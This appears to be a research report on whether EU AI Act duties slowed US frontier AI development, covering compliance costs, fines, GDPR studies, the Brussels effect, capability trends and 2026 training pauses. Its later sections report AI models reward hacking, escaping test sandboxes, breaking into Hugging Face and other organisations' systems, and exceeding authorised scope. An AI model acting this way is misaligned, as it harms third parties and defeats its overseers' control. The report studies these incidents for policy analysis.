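The best-known official cost estimate for the AI Act covers its rules for high-risk systems. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission put the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The estimate predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Scaling it up by the price of a frontier model would make no sense, because a developer writes one safety framework and one copyright policy whether the training run costs $100 million or $10 billion.

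As a deliberately high guess, suppose Anthropic employed 200 people full-time on the European rules, at $1 million each per year including tests and outside lawyers. That would be nearly 4% of its roughly 5,300 employees. The $200 million cost would be 0.3% of the assumed revenue, which under the formula means a delay of less than a day at g = 5.

Staff time could matter more than money. A developer can hire more lawyers fairly easily, but few of its people know how to prepare a frontier training run. If European duties took 1% of those people's time and their work took 1% longer as a result, they would lose nearly four days a year. Unlike a steady loss of budget, this delay would accumulate, because every later project would also take longer. They could avoid most of it by delegating the documents.

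Developers would have to do some of this work even without EU rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and commitments for frontier models, including those of California, New York and the EU. It finds four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. A company that already does this for California therefore has less extra work to do for the EU.

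The EU still requires more in total. CSIS finds that its rules cover more models and more kinds of risk, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any current US state law. Slaughter and May says that a foreign developer's EU representative has to do more than receive correspondence, which adds internal work and liability. An estimate of the European cost should count only these additions, not the cost of the whole safety department.

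### Fines

The AI Act's limit on fines, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million if that is more, refers to turnover in the preceding financial year. It is therefore low for a company that is growing fast:

maximum fine as a share of current revenue = 3% ÷ growth in revenue since the preceding year

The Commission could fine Anthropic at most about $138 million in 2026, which is 3% of the company's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at almost 15 times the 2025 level, so the maximum fine was about 0.2% of annualized revenue, or 18 hours' worth. If the company spread the fine evenly across its spending, the formula would give a delay of about half a day.

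The maximum fine will rise sharply in 2027. If Anthropic earns as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and the limit will be $1.5 billion. If sales triple again in 2027, that would be only 1% of that year's revenue.

Growth protects older companies much less. Alphabet, which owns Google, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, so 3% of the group's turnover would be over $12 billion. If its revenue grew by 15% in a year, the maximum fine would be 2.6% of current revenue. But Alphabet has large profits from advertising and could pay the fine without cutting its training budget.

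The Commission must set fines in proportion to the seriousness and length of the breach, so a first fine would probably be well below the limit. Under the GDPR, fines for the most serious breaches can reach 4% of the preceding year's turnover, or about $184 million for Anthropic in 2026. A developer has more reason to fear exclusion from the EU market than a fine, because on the assumptions used above, a year without EU sales would cost Anthropic about 70 times as much as the largest AI Act fine it could have received in 2026.

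### Meta's pause on European posts

Besides adding costs, a rule can restrict the data available for training. The clearest case began in May 2024, when Meta told Europeans it would train its models on their public Facebook and Instagram posts from 26 June. It relied on "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if its interest outweighs the effect on people. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in eleven countries, and on 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission. Martens explains that European regulators doubted whether legitimate interest was a sufficient legal basis for this use.

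Meta resumed in the United Kingdom in September 2024, after making it easier for users to object. In December, the EU's data protection authorities published a joint opinion that legitimate interest could justify training an AI model under certain conditions. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead in the EU and started on 27 May, eleven months later than planned. By then it had given users clearer notices, a simpler objection form and more time, and had taken steps to remove identifying details from the training data.

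The pause does not seem to have delayed any model. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Llama 3.2 in September and the first Llama 4 models in April 2025, all without using European posts. The pre-training data for Llama 3.1 ended in December 2023, so the pause came too late to affect it. Llama 4 was trained partly on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, but Meta could still use Americans' posts.

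When Meta held its assistant back from Europe in June 2024, it said that without local information it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience". Its complaint was about quality and release in Europe, not the training schedule in the United States.

One possible exception is Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which Meta postponed in the spring of 2025. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that engineers were struggling to improve it enough. The lack of European posts could in principle have made this harder, but Meta did not say so, and short social media posts do little to improve a model's mathematics and programming, the skills on which developers compete. Meta's case is best classed as training done differently for eleven months, with no known loss of speed.

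### Copyright opt-outs

Copyright holders can keep more text out of training than data protection regulators have kept out so far. Website owners usually reserve their rights under EU copyright law in a file called robots.txt, which specifies what automated programs may collect.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the restrictions on 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. Within about a year, websites had closed off at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. These restrictions come from websites all over the world, and many would exist without European law, but EU law gives them legal force for developers that might otherwise ignore them.

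In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text with and without the sites that had opted out. The two versions did about equally well on general knowledge, but in specialised fields such as biomedicine, models did worse when the training data left out the major publishers.

This suggests that opt-outs make a model worse in some subjects but hardly delay it. The models were tiny by frontier standards, though, and a very large model may need rare sources more. A developer can buy licences for the most valuable sources. Each additional $1 billion spent on licences would be about 1.5% of the assumed $65 billion revenue, and would delay the model by three to five days if the company cut its compute in proportion.

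### What the GDPR did to investment and new products

Economists have had time to measure the GDPR's effects, and critics of the AI Act often cite their results. Martens calls four studies considerable evidence that the GDPR reduced investment in online consumer services in the EU, although strictly speaking the studies measured different things.

Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which assumes that without the law, the European figures would have changed as the American ones did. European technology companies fell behind American ones in the number of deals and in the money raised per deal.

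Demirer and colleagues used the same method on seven years of records from a large cloud company. European firms reduced the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15% compared with similar American firms. The researchers estimate that the law raised the cost of data by about 20% on average.

Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver studied 1,084 online companies that used the same web traffic measurement software. After the law took effect, recorded page views by EU users and recorded online sales both fell by about 12%. Part of this fall occurred only in the records, because some visitors refused to let the sites record them. In the fourth study, Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that the sites reduced the number of outside services they used for functions such as advertising and traffic measurement. Google lost less than its smaller competitors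 and gained market share.

The largest effect on new products is reported in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022), which Martens does not mention in this context. The study examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared because of GDPR, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Martens allows, however, that consumers may be better off without some services that intrude on their privacy.

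Together, the studies are good evidence that the GDPR hurt small companies that depend on personal data, but weak evidence about frontier training in the United States. App makers and young European companies often had little money for lawyers, while frontier developers can spend hundreds of millions with little strain. The companies studied also needed data about their own customers, whereas frontier models learn mostly from public text and code, and increasingly from tasks with automatic checks.

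Another limit of the venture capital study is that the gap between Europe and the United States would widen if the GDPR led investors to move money from Berlin to San Francisco, even though the world's total investment would not change. Some of that money could have reached American AI developers. Google's gain in market share also suggests that a costly privacy law can strengthen a company large enough to train frontier models.

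## See what US developers and lawmakers took over from Europe

European rules could also change how American developers train models, even if the EU orders nothing and the developers lose little revenue. A US developer might apply a European rule to a model it sells everywhere, because one version is cheaper than two. This is the de facto form of the Brussels effect, which Bradford described for the GDPR. In the de jure form, lawmakers elsewhere copy the rule, and developers then have to follow it at home.

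### Conditions for a de facto effect

According to Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a company that faces a new European rule decides whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to follow the rule everywhere or make a separate version of its product for Europe. A de facto Brussels effect occurs only if the company stays and sells the compliant version outside the EU too.

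Siegmann and Anderljung name five conditions that favour this outcome. They wrote three months before ChatGPT appeared and discussed a draft of the AI Act that had no chapter on general-purpose models. The last column of the table shows how their conditions apply to current frontier models.

| Condition | Why it matters | Does it hold for frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| Market | A large EU market keeps companies in, and multinational sellers carry the standard abroad | Mostly: a few developers sell worldwide, but the EU may bring in only 11–15% of their revenue |
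| Strictness | EU rules must go beyond other countries' rules on some point | Yes, though less so since US states passed their own laws |
| Regulatory capacity | Officials must write workable rules and punish breaches | Uncertain, since enforcement began only in August 2026 |
| Inelastic demand and supply | Compliance must not shrink the market much | Yes for paperwork, less clearly for limits on training data |
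| Cost of separate versions | Companies prefer one version if a second is expensive | Yes for pre-training, rarely for features |

The cost of separate versions matters most here. A developer that stays in the EU will use one version everywhere if

cost of a second version > profit lost elsewhere by selling the EU version there

Repeating the assumed 90-day run on 400,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $1.7 billion at $2 per chip-hour. That is about 3% of non-EU sales for a company with $65 billion in annual revenue, 85% of it from outside the EU. If the company trains one of these models a year, it would train a second version only if the European rule cost it more than that. The loss would actually have to be larger, because the second run would occupy chips the company needs for its next model.

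This favours a single standard for pre-training data. X and Meta each trained their models for worldwide use, so when they left out Europeans' posts, Americans also got models trained without those posts. Similarly, a developer that respects European copyright opt-outs in its only pre-training run gives its American customers a model trained without the opted-out works.

Features are much easier to separate by region. Apple held back Apple Intelligence from iPhones in the EU and released it unchanged elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung expected much of the Digital Markets Act to have little de facto effect outside the EU because companies can separate features this way. A developer can also withhold a model from Europe, as Meta did with several, and the European rule then has no effect on the American version.

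Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was possible for foundation models, which others build products on, if compliance required fundamental changes. Most duties in Chapter V instead require documents, tests and security. A developer may still meet these duties for every customer, since testing a model only for its European users would save little.

### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, now SpaceXAI, had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the best-known Chinese developers had still not signed. Of the five American companies that use the most compute for frontier work, three had signed the whole Code, one had signed a single chapter and one had refused.

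Signing the EU code of practice is weak evidence that a company changed anything. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, which gives a company a reason to sign even if it already follows most of the Code. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. When Anthropic announced that it intended to sign, it said the Code advanced values it had long championed.

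### Training-data summaries on enforcement day

Public summaries of training data are a better test of European influence because leading developers were not already publishing them. An earlier count in Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although the EU had required them for new models since August 2025.

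By the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026, all three had published at least one summary. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries and thought that another 20 models should have had one, not counting older models whose deadline is August 2027 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). These counts don't show that two-thirds of models complied, because some summaries cover a whole family of models.

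The researchers graded 38 of the summaries, giving most a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Many developers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. No developer listed the websites it had crawled itself, although the Commission's template calls for them. Some summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act.

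OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab counted Sol's as missing but acknowledged that OpenAI might not need a separate one if Sol is built on Luna. The lab's count is preliminary and depends on such judgements.

Approaching enforcement is the most plausible reason OpenAI, Google and xAI began to publish their summaries. Anyone in the United States can read them too, so the European duty has spread some information beyond Europe. The duty has probably not slowed training, since a developer can write such a general document after the training run from records it already keeps.

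### Whether the company practices came from Europe

For safety frameworks, the order of events suggests that much of the influence went the other way.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order sets a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
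| May 2024 | Leading AI companies sign safety commitments at a summit in Seoul |
| June 2024 | The EU enacts the AI Act |
| July 2025 | Independent experts finish the Code of Practice |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a framework for the Californian and European rules |

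A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI both had one before the AI Act became law. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* claims that the company's existing practices helped to shape the Act's Code of Practice. The dates support this claim, though a developer has an interest in presenting itself as the model for a law. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code with company frameworks, and CSIS reports that it found a great deal of alignment.

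The dates don't rule out European influence. EU lawmakers were already negotiating rules for general-purpose models in 2023, and companies may have hoped that voluntary frameworks would make those rules lighter. But Meta is a counterexample to the idea that developers adopted frameworks to satisfy the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates version 1.1 of Meta's framework to 14 July 2025, four days before the company refused to sign. The same source dates xAI's framework to 20 August, about three weeks after The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* reported that xAI would sign the safety chapter. That timing fits European influence better, although xAI had also promised a framework in Seoul.

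European duties have changed how OpenAI describes its practices. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the framework California requires and the public summary the Code requires. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

The part of the new document on harmful manipulation, one of the Code's systemic risks, probably does come from Europe. OpenAI may have tested for manipulation anyway, but no American state law gave it a reason to include the subject.

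The European rules did little to preserve Anthropic's voluntary pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The AI Act's duties for new models had applied for more than six months by then, though the Commission could not yet impose fines. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic remained committed to Measure 4.2, which covers when development may proceed. But developers judge their own risks under that measure, so Anthropic was free to drop its stricter pledge.

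### What the state laws share with the European rules

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 had become law by mid-2026. CSIS found the same four basic duties in every framework it compared, including these laws and the European rules. The table, drawn from that comparison, shows where they differ.

| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
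| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days | Usually 15 days | 72 hours | Usually 15 days |
| Loss of control over AI | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Large-scale manipulation | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's compute threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, but the 90-day training run assumed above would exceed both compute thresholds.

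The American threshold came from Biden's executive order. According to CSIS, the order also became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, so on this point Europe borrowed from the United States. New York then adopted California's revenue criterion in the final version of its law, which is a clearer case of copying than any between Brussels and an American state.

California's lawmakers had proposed outside evaluation before the European Code was finished. An earlier bill, SB 1047, included duties for outside auditors, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. State senators added outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025, the month the Code appeared, but the earlier bill suggests that the idea did not come from Europe. The requirement was later dropped from SB 53, and New York's lawmakers removed it from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition.

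The deadline for reporting incidents is more likely to have come from Europe. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours. SB 53 usually gives them 15 days, which is also the longest period in the Code, but only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Europe also allows more time for less serious incidents, but 15 days is too common a deadline to prove that California copied it.

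Some of the same people were involved in both the Californian and European rules. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the group on transparency and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. CSIS calls the result "coevolution", in which officials, researchers, campaigners and the same few companies developed these rules together between 2023 and 2025.

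Companies can also spread European rules by lobbying. Siegmann and Anderljung explain that a company that already follows an EU rule everywhere has reason to want the same rule at home, because it would then bind local competitors too. They found only one EU law that had demonstrably spread this way, a scheme for environmental management. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, but it gave as its reasons its belief in transparency and its wish for a federal law, and it praised the flexibility that SB 53 leaves to developers. It had also proposed its own framework for legislators to use, so American lawmakers had a domestic industry model to copy.

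Showing that Europe shaped American rules requires a provision that appeared in Europe first and has no obvious American source, not just the similarity that people often take as proof. Few of the main provisions meet both conditions, though Europe may have contributed to many of them through the shared drafting process.

### Whether the Brussels effect is fading or reviving

Researchers disagreed about the AI Act's influence abroad before it was final. Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of it to have both forms of the Brussels effect, particularly for high-risk products such as medical devices. They thought a de jure effect was much less likely in US federal law than in states such as California. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution was more sceptical in his 2022 essay, *The EU AI Act Will Have Global Impact, but a Limited Brussels Effect*.

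The Brussels Times' 2026 opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* argues that critics have dismissed the effect too soon. It cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies worldwide. Nearly half of the companies that mentioned the AI Act in their disclosures were headquartered outside the EU, and more of these were in the United States than in any other country.

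This is good evidence that American companies pay attention to the AI Act, but it doesn't establish that they follow it outside Europe. A New York bank with customers in Paris would mention the law even if it complied only in Paris. The analysis also covers companies that use AI, most of which never train a frontier model. The Brussels Times acknowledges that some US firms responded to earlier European laws by changing only their EU services.

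Labels for AI-generated content are a more promising case for those who see a revival. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required machine-readable marks on such content. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed a separate voluntary code on labelling. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI says it is extending its marks from images to audio and working towards other kinds of content, including text, in line with that code. Marks are most useful if they stay on a picture when it crosses a border, so developers have some reason to add them everywhere. However, OpenAI had begun this work before the requirement applied, so the European rule may mainly have extended it.

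CSIS's account fits frontier safety rules better than the view that the Brussels effect is strong or the view that there is none. Europe's contribution is easier to see in training-data summaries, copyright policies and perhaps labels. Europe would then have a real effect on frontier models, but only in a few areas.

### When the shared practices take up time

A practice that spreads from Europe can slow frontier development only if it delays training or takes staff and chips away from it. The next table shows how much Europe contributed to each practice and when the work takes place. The judgements in the middle column are approximate and based on the evidence above.

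| Practice | Europe's contribution | When it takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting copyright opt-outs | Large | Before training, while staff filter the data |
| Estimating compute and notifying the Commission | Large | Before or during training, with no wait for approval |
| Publishing a safety framework | Small | Before training at the earliest, but no run has to wait for it |
| Protecting the model against theft | Small | Before training if a site needs better security, then throughout |
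| Testing for risks during development | Moderate | During training |
| Outside evaluation | Moderate | Mostly before release |
| Testing for harmful manipulation | Probably large | Mostly before release |
| Summarizing the training data | Large | Only before release |
| Labelling AI-generated content | Moderate | Mostly before release |

Respecting copyright opt-outs is the only practice in the table with both a large European contribution and substantial work before training. This work delays a training run only if the data are the last thing to be ready. Risk tests during development need not stop training, because staff can test a saved copy of the model while the run continues. The tests use some chips and researchers' time, and they would delay the run if the developer chose to wait for the results or if the results were bad enough to require a pause.

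American commitments now cover some of the same stages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training as well as deployment, and to have independent outsiders check the controls. Meta accepted these outside checks after refusing the European Code.

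The accord followed several incidents in which models had gained access to outside computer systems. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If a developer slows a training run in 2027 to meet those standards, the delay could have happened without its European duties, even though they may require similar work.

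## Look for a slowdown in US frontier work and its causes

American developers slowed some of their work in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their training for days or weeks, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Most of these interruptions came between July and October, when the Commission gained its power to fine developers and began sending them formal questions. The dates alone don't show whether European law contributed.

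### Three tests for blaming a foreign rule

A claim that a foreign rule slowed frontier development should pass three tests:

- **Timing:** the slowdown begins after the rule starts to apply, or after developers start preparing for it.
- **Mechanism:** there is a known way for the rule to affect the training run, such as a duty to pause, a ban on some data, or a loss of money large enough to shrink the run.
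- **Documents:** the developer gives the rule as a reason in its own reports, court filings or accounts.

A claim that the AI Act slowed US frontier work is weak without evidence of both a slowdown and its cause. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and six weeks later OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. The timing doesn't show that the Act caused this faster progress, and timing alone wouldn't show that it caused a slowdown either.

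A mechanism shows only that a rule could have had an effect. Documents are usually the best evidence of a developer's reasons, but a company may blame a law it wants changed, or keep quiet about one it may have broken.

### The capability trend since August 2025

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later. GPT-5 is a convenient starting point because OpenAI must have trained it before the duties applied, and because Epoch sets its scale so that GPT-5 scores 150.

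| From | To | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, 136.6 (September 2024) | GPT-5, 150 (August 2025) | 14.8 |
| GPT-5, 150 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 (June 2026) | 14.9 |
| GPT-5, 150 | GPT-6 Astra, 167 (September 2026) | 15.8 |
| GPT-5, 150 | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 (November 2026) | 19.1 |

The first row covers the eleven months before GPT-5, and the others cover the time since. The later rows show no slowdown after the duties began. The first row's rate is sensitive to its starting point and would be only 11.5 points a year if measured from o1 in December 2024. Epoch's trend of 14 points a year is a steadier comparison because it is fitted to all the record-setting reasoning models.

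The November record is the most surprising. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored above the pre-Astra trend. They say AI systems' contributions to AI research could speed up progress, but warn that this score is a single data point.

### Delays too short for the index to show

At 15 points a year, one point on the index equals about 24 days of progress. Epoch changed how it calculates the index in November 2026, and the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average. Astra's score rose from 167 in September to 169 in November, equivalent to seven weeks of progress, although OpenAI had not released a new version in between.

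The score of any single model is even less certain. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 159.3 to 165.8, which is about three points, or some 73 days, either way. A trend based on many models is more precise, but it still wouldn't reveal a delay of the size estimated for European rules, because two weeks would lower the best score by only 0.6 points.

Records also come at irregular intervals, so the result depends on the day you measure. On 1 September 2026, the best score was still Claude Fable 5's from June, and progress since GPT-5 was less than 12 points a year. Two days later OpenAI released Astra, and the figure rose to almost 16.

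A lasting slowdown is easier to detect than a single delay, but it takes time to show. If European duties had cut the pace from 15 points a year to 12 starting in August 2025, the best score by November 2026 would have been 3.8 points lower than without them, only slightly more than the uncertainty in one leading model's score.

Even a perfectly measured, steady trend would not prove that the rules had no effect, because more chips, better methods or AI help with research could have made up for time lost to compliance. The index also dates models by their public release, so a developer that uses a strong model internally without releasing it looks slow on the index while its research continues.

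### The interruptions of 2026

What developers say they stopped is therefore better evidence than the trend. Most of the interruptions affected reinforcement learning (RL).

| Time in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | One RL run, which it took back to an earlier version | 3 days of training lost |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to RL tasks | About a month |
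| From July | OpenAI | Research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Varied |
| July to August | OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | 2 weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Not stated |
| August | Anthropic | RL in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, some longer |
| About 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | RL and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
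| October | OpenAI | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

Anthropic's interruptions began before the summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in February the company undid three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun "reward hacking", or earning high scores without doing the task properly. For example, the model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer.

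By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments (tasks with their tools and scoring) faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which might teach them to hide their actual reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Anthropic doesn't say that training stopped during the freeze.

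The same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pre-training or RL to work on safeguards. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. These moves must have taken time away from new models, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how much.

The summer interruptions followed security incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests because of a mistake in an outside company's test setup. Anthropic then paused training in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The company said it needed the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its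 sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the paused training had resumed by the end of August.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It examined each kind of work before allowing it to continue. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold.

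On 7 August, OpenAI added that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack capabilities in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the large RL run on 28 August but kept holding back some smaller experiments.

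In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed RL training and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October. Inference means running a finished model, so the 11-day pause also affected staff who used these models in their work.

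Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to 17 November. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 in October, its customers would have had a new model two and a half to seven weeks earlier.

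### How much the pauses delayed the frontier

At least one of these interruptions probably delayed the public frontier. OpenAI says the interruption held up parts of Astra's development and release, and no competitor had released a model with an equally high score before Astra came out. Any delay to Astra's launch would therefore have delayed the public frontier by the same amount. OpenAI does not say how long the overall delay was.

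The safeguards also use compute for as long as they run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the inference it monitors. If that inference accounts for half of the company's research compute, the same chips can now do about 9% less research. With compute growing fivefold a year, the formula used for European revenue losses gives a delay of 22 days, about three times the delay from losing all EU sales for 71 days. The half is an assumption, but safeguards that a developer chooses for itself can clearly cause a longer delay than a late European release.

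None of this is visible in the capability trend. If the index doesn't show a delay that OpenAI reports, we can't use it to rule out a delay of similar size caused by European regulation.

### Whether European law explains the pauses

Dates alone can't show whether the AI Act slowed frontier work, so stopping at the timing test is the usual error at this step. A critic of the Act could blame it for the longest pauses because they came around 2 August, when the Commission's enforcement powers began, while a defender could conclude from the rising index that the duties caused no slowdown.

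The dates fit the security incidents better than they fit enforcement. Anthropic's February and April interruptions came months before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI restricted its research runs immediately after the July break-in and announced its two-week RL pause on 18 August, six days before the AI Office sent its first formal questions. The September pause came nearly four weeks after those questions, but it also followed another escape.

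European regulation could plausibly cause a slowdown through the Code of Practice, which both companies signed. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that finds its agents attacking other companies might have to pause if it judges the risk unacceptable. But it would also have strong reasons to pause without the Code, including lawsuits, lost customers and the danger of a worse attack.

The documents contain no evidence that European law caused the pauses. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September and Anthropic's post of 31 August describe the pauses in detail without mentioning it. OpenAI refers to its own Preparedness Framework, and both companies discuss containment, monitoring and alignment (whether the models behave as intended). The press reports attribute the September pause to the escape.

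The companies may have had a reason not to mention European law when explaining the pauses. Describing a pause as compliance with the AI Act could weaken any later argument that the Act's research exemption covers internal tests. But US developers have often publicly blamed European law when they held products back from the EU, and blaming it would have been convenient here too. Most likely, the incidents caused the pauses and European duties were at most an additional reason.

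### What the Commission did

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer incidents before they told the public, according to a Reuters report carried by Financial Express. The Commission's later steps were formal but limited.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| End of July | Announces 38 additional staff for the AI Office |
| 2 August | Gains its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
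| From 24 August | Sends information requests to more than 30 companies |
| October | Seeks details from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| 6 November | Sends both companies further questions |
| 24 November | Receives their replies |
| December | Prepares formal proceedings, which might not begin until January |

The first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the AI Office found them insufficient.

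The November questions concerned the incidents themselves. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many there had been and which had affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that the companies had sent incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

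Uuk says the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) gives 24 November as the date of the replies and says the Commission had not imposed a penalty.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open proceedings in December or January. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the AI Act's exemptions for research. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

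No public evidence shows that any of these steps altered a training run. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluation before release among the Commission's powers, and such an evaluation could delay a launch if it found a serious problem. But the Commission said it had so far only asked for information. Answering takes work from lawyers and security staff, but developers can continue training in the meantime.

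The questions may still have influenced later decisions. A company that has to explain its sandboxes to a regulator has a reason to improve them before its next training run. OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun such improvements in August, so it will be hard to separate the Commission's influence from that of the incidents. The planned proceedings could make the Commission's influence easier to identify if it demands a particular safeguard and the developer has to stop training to build it.

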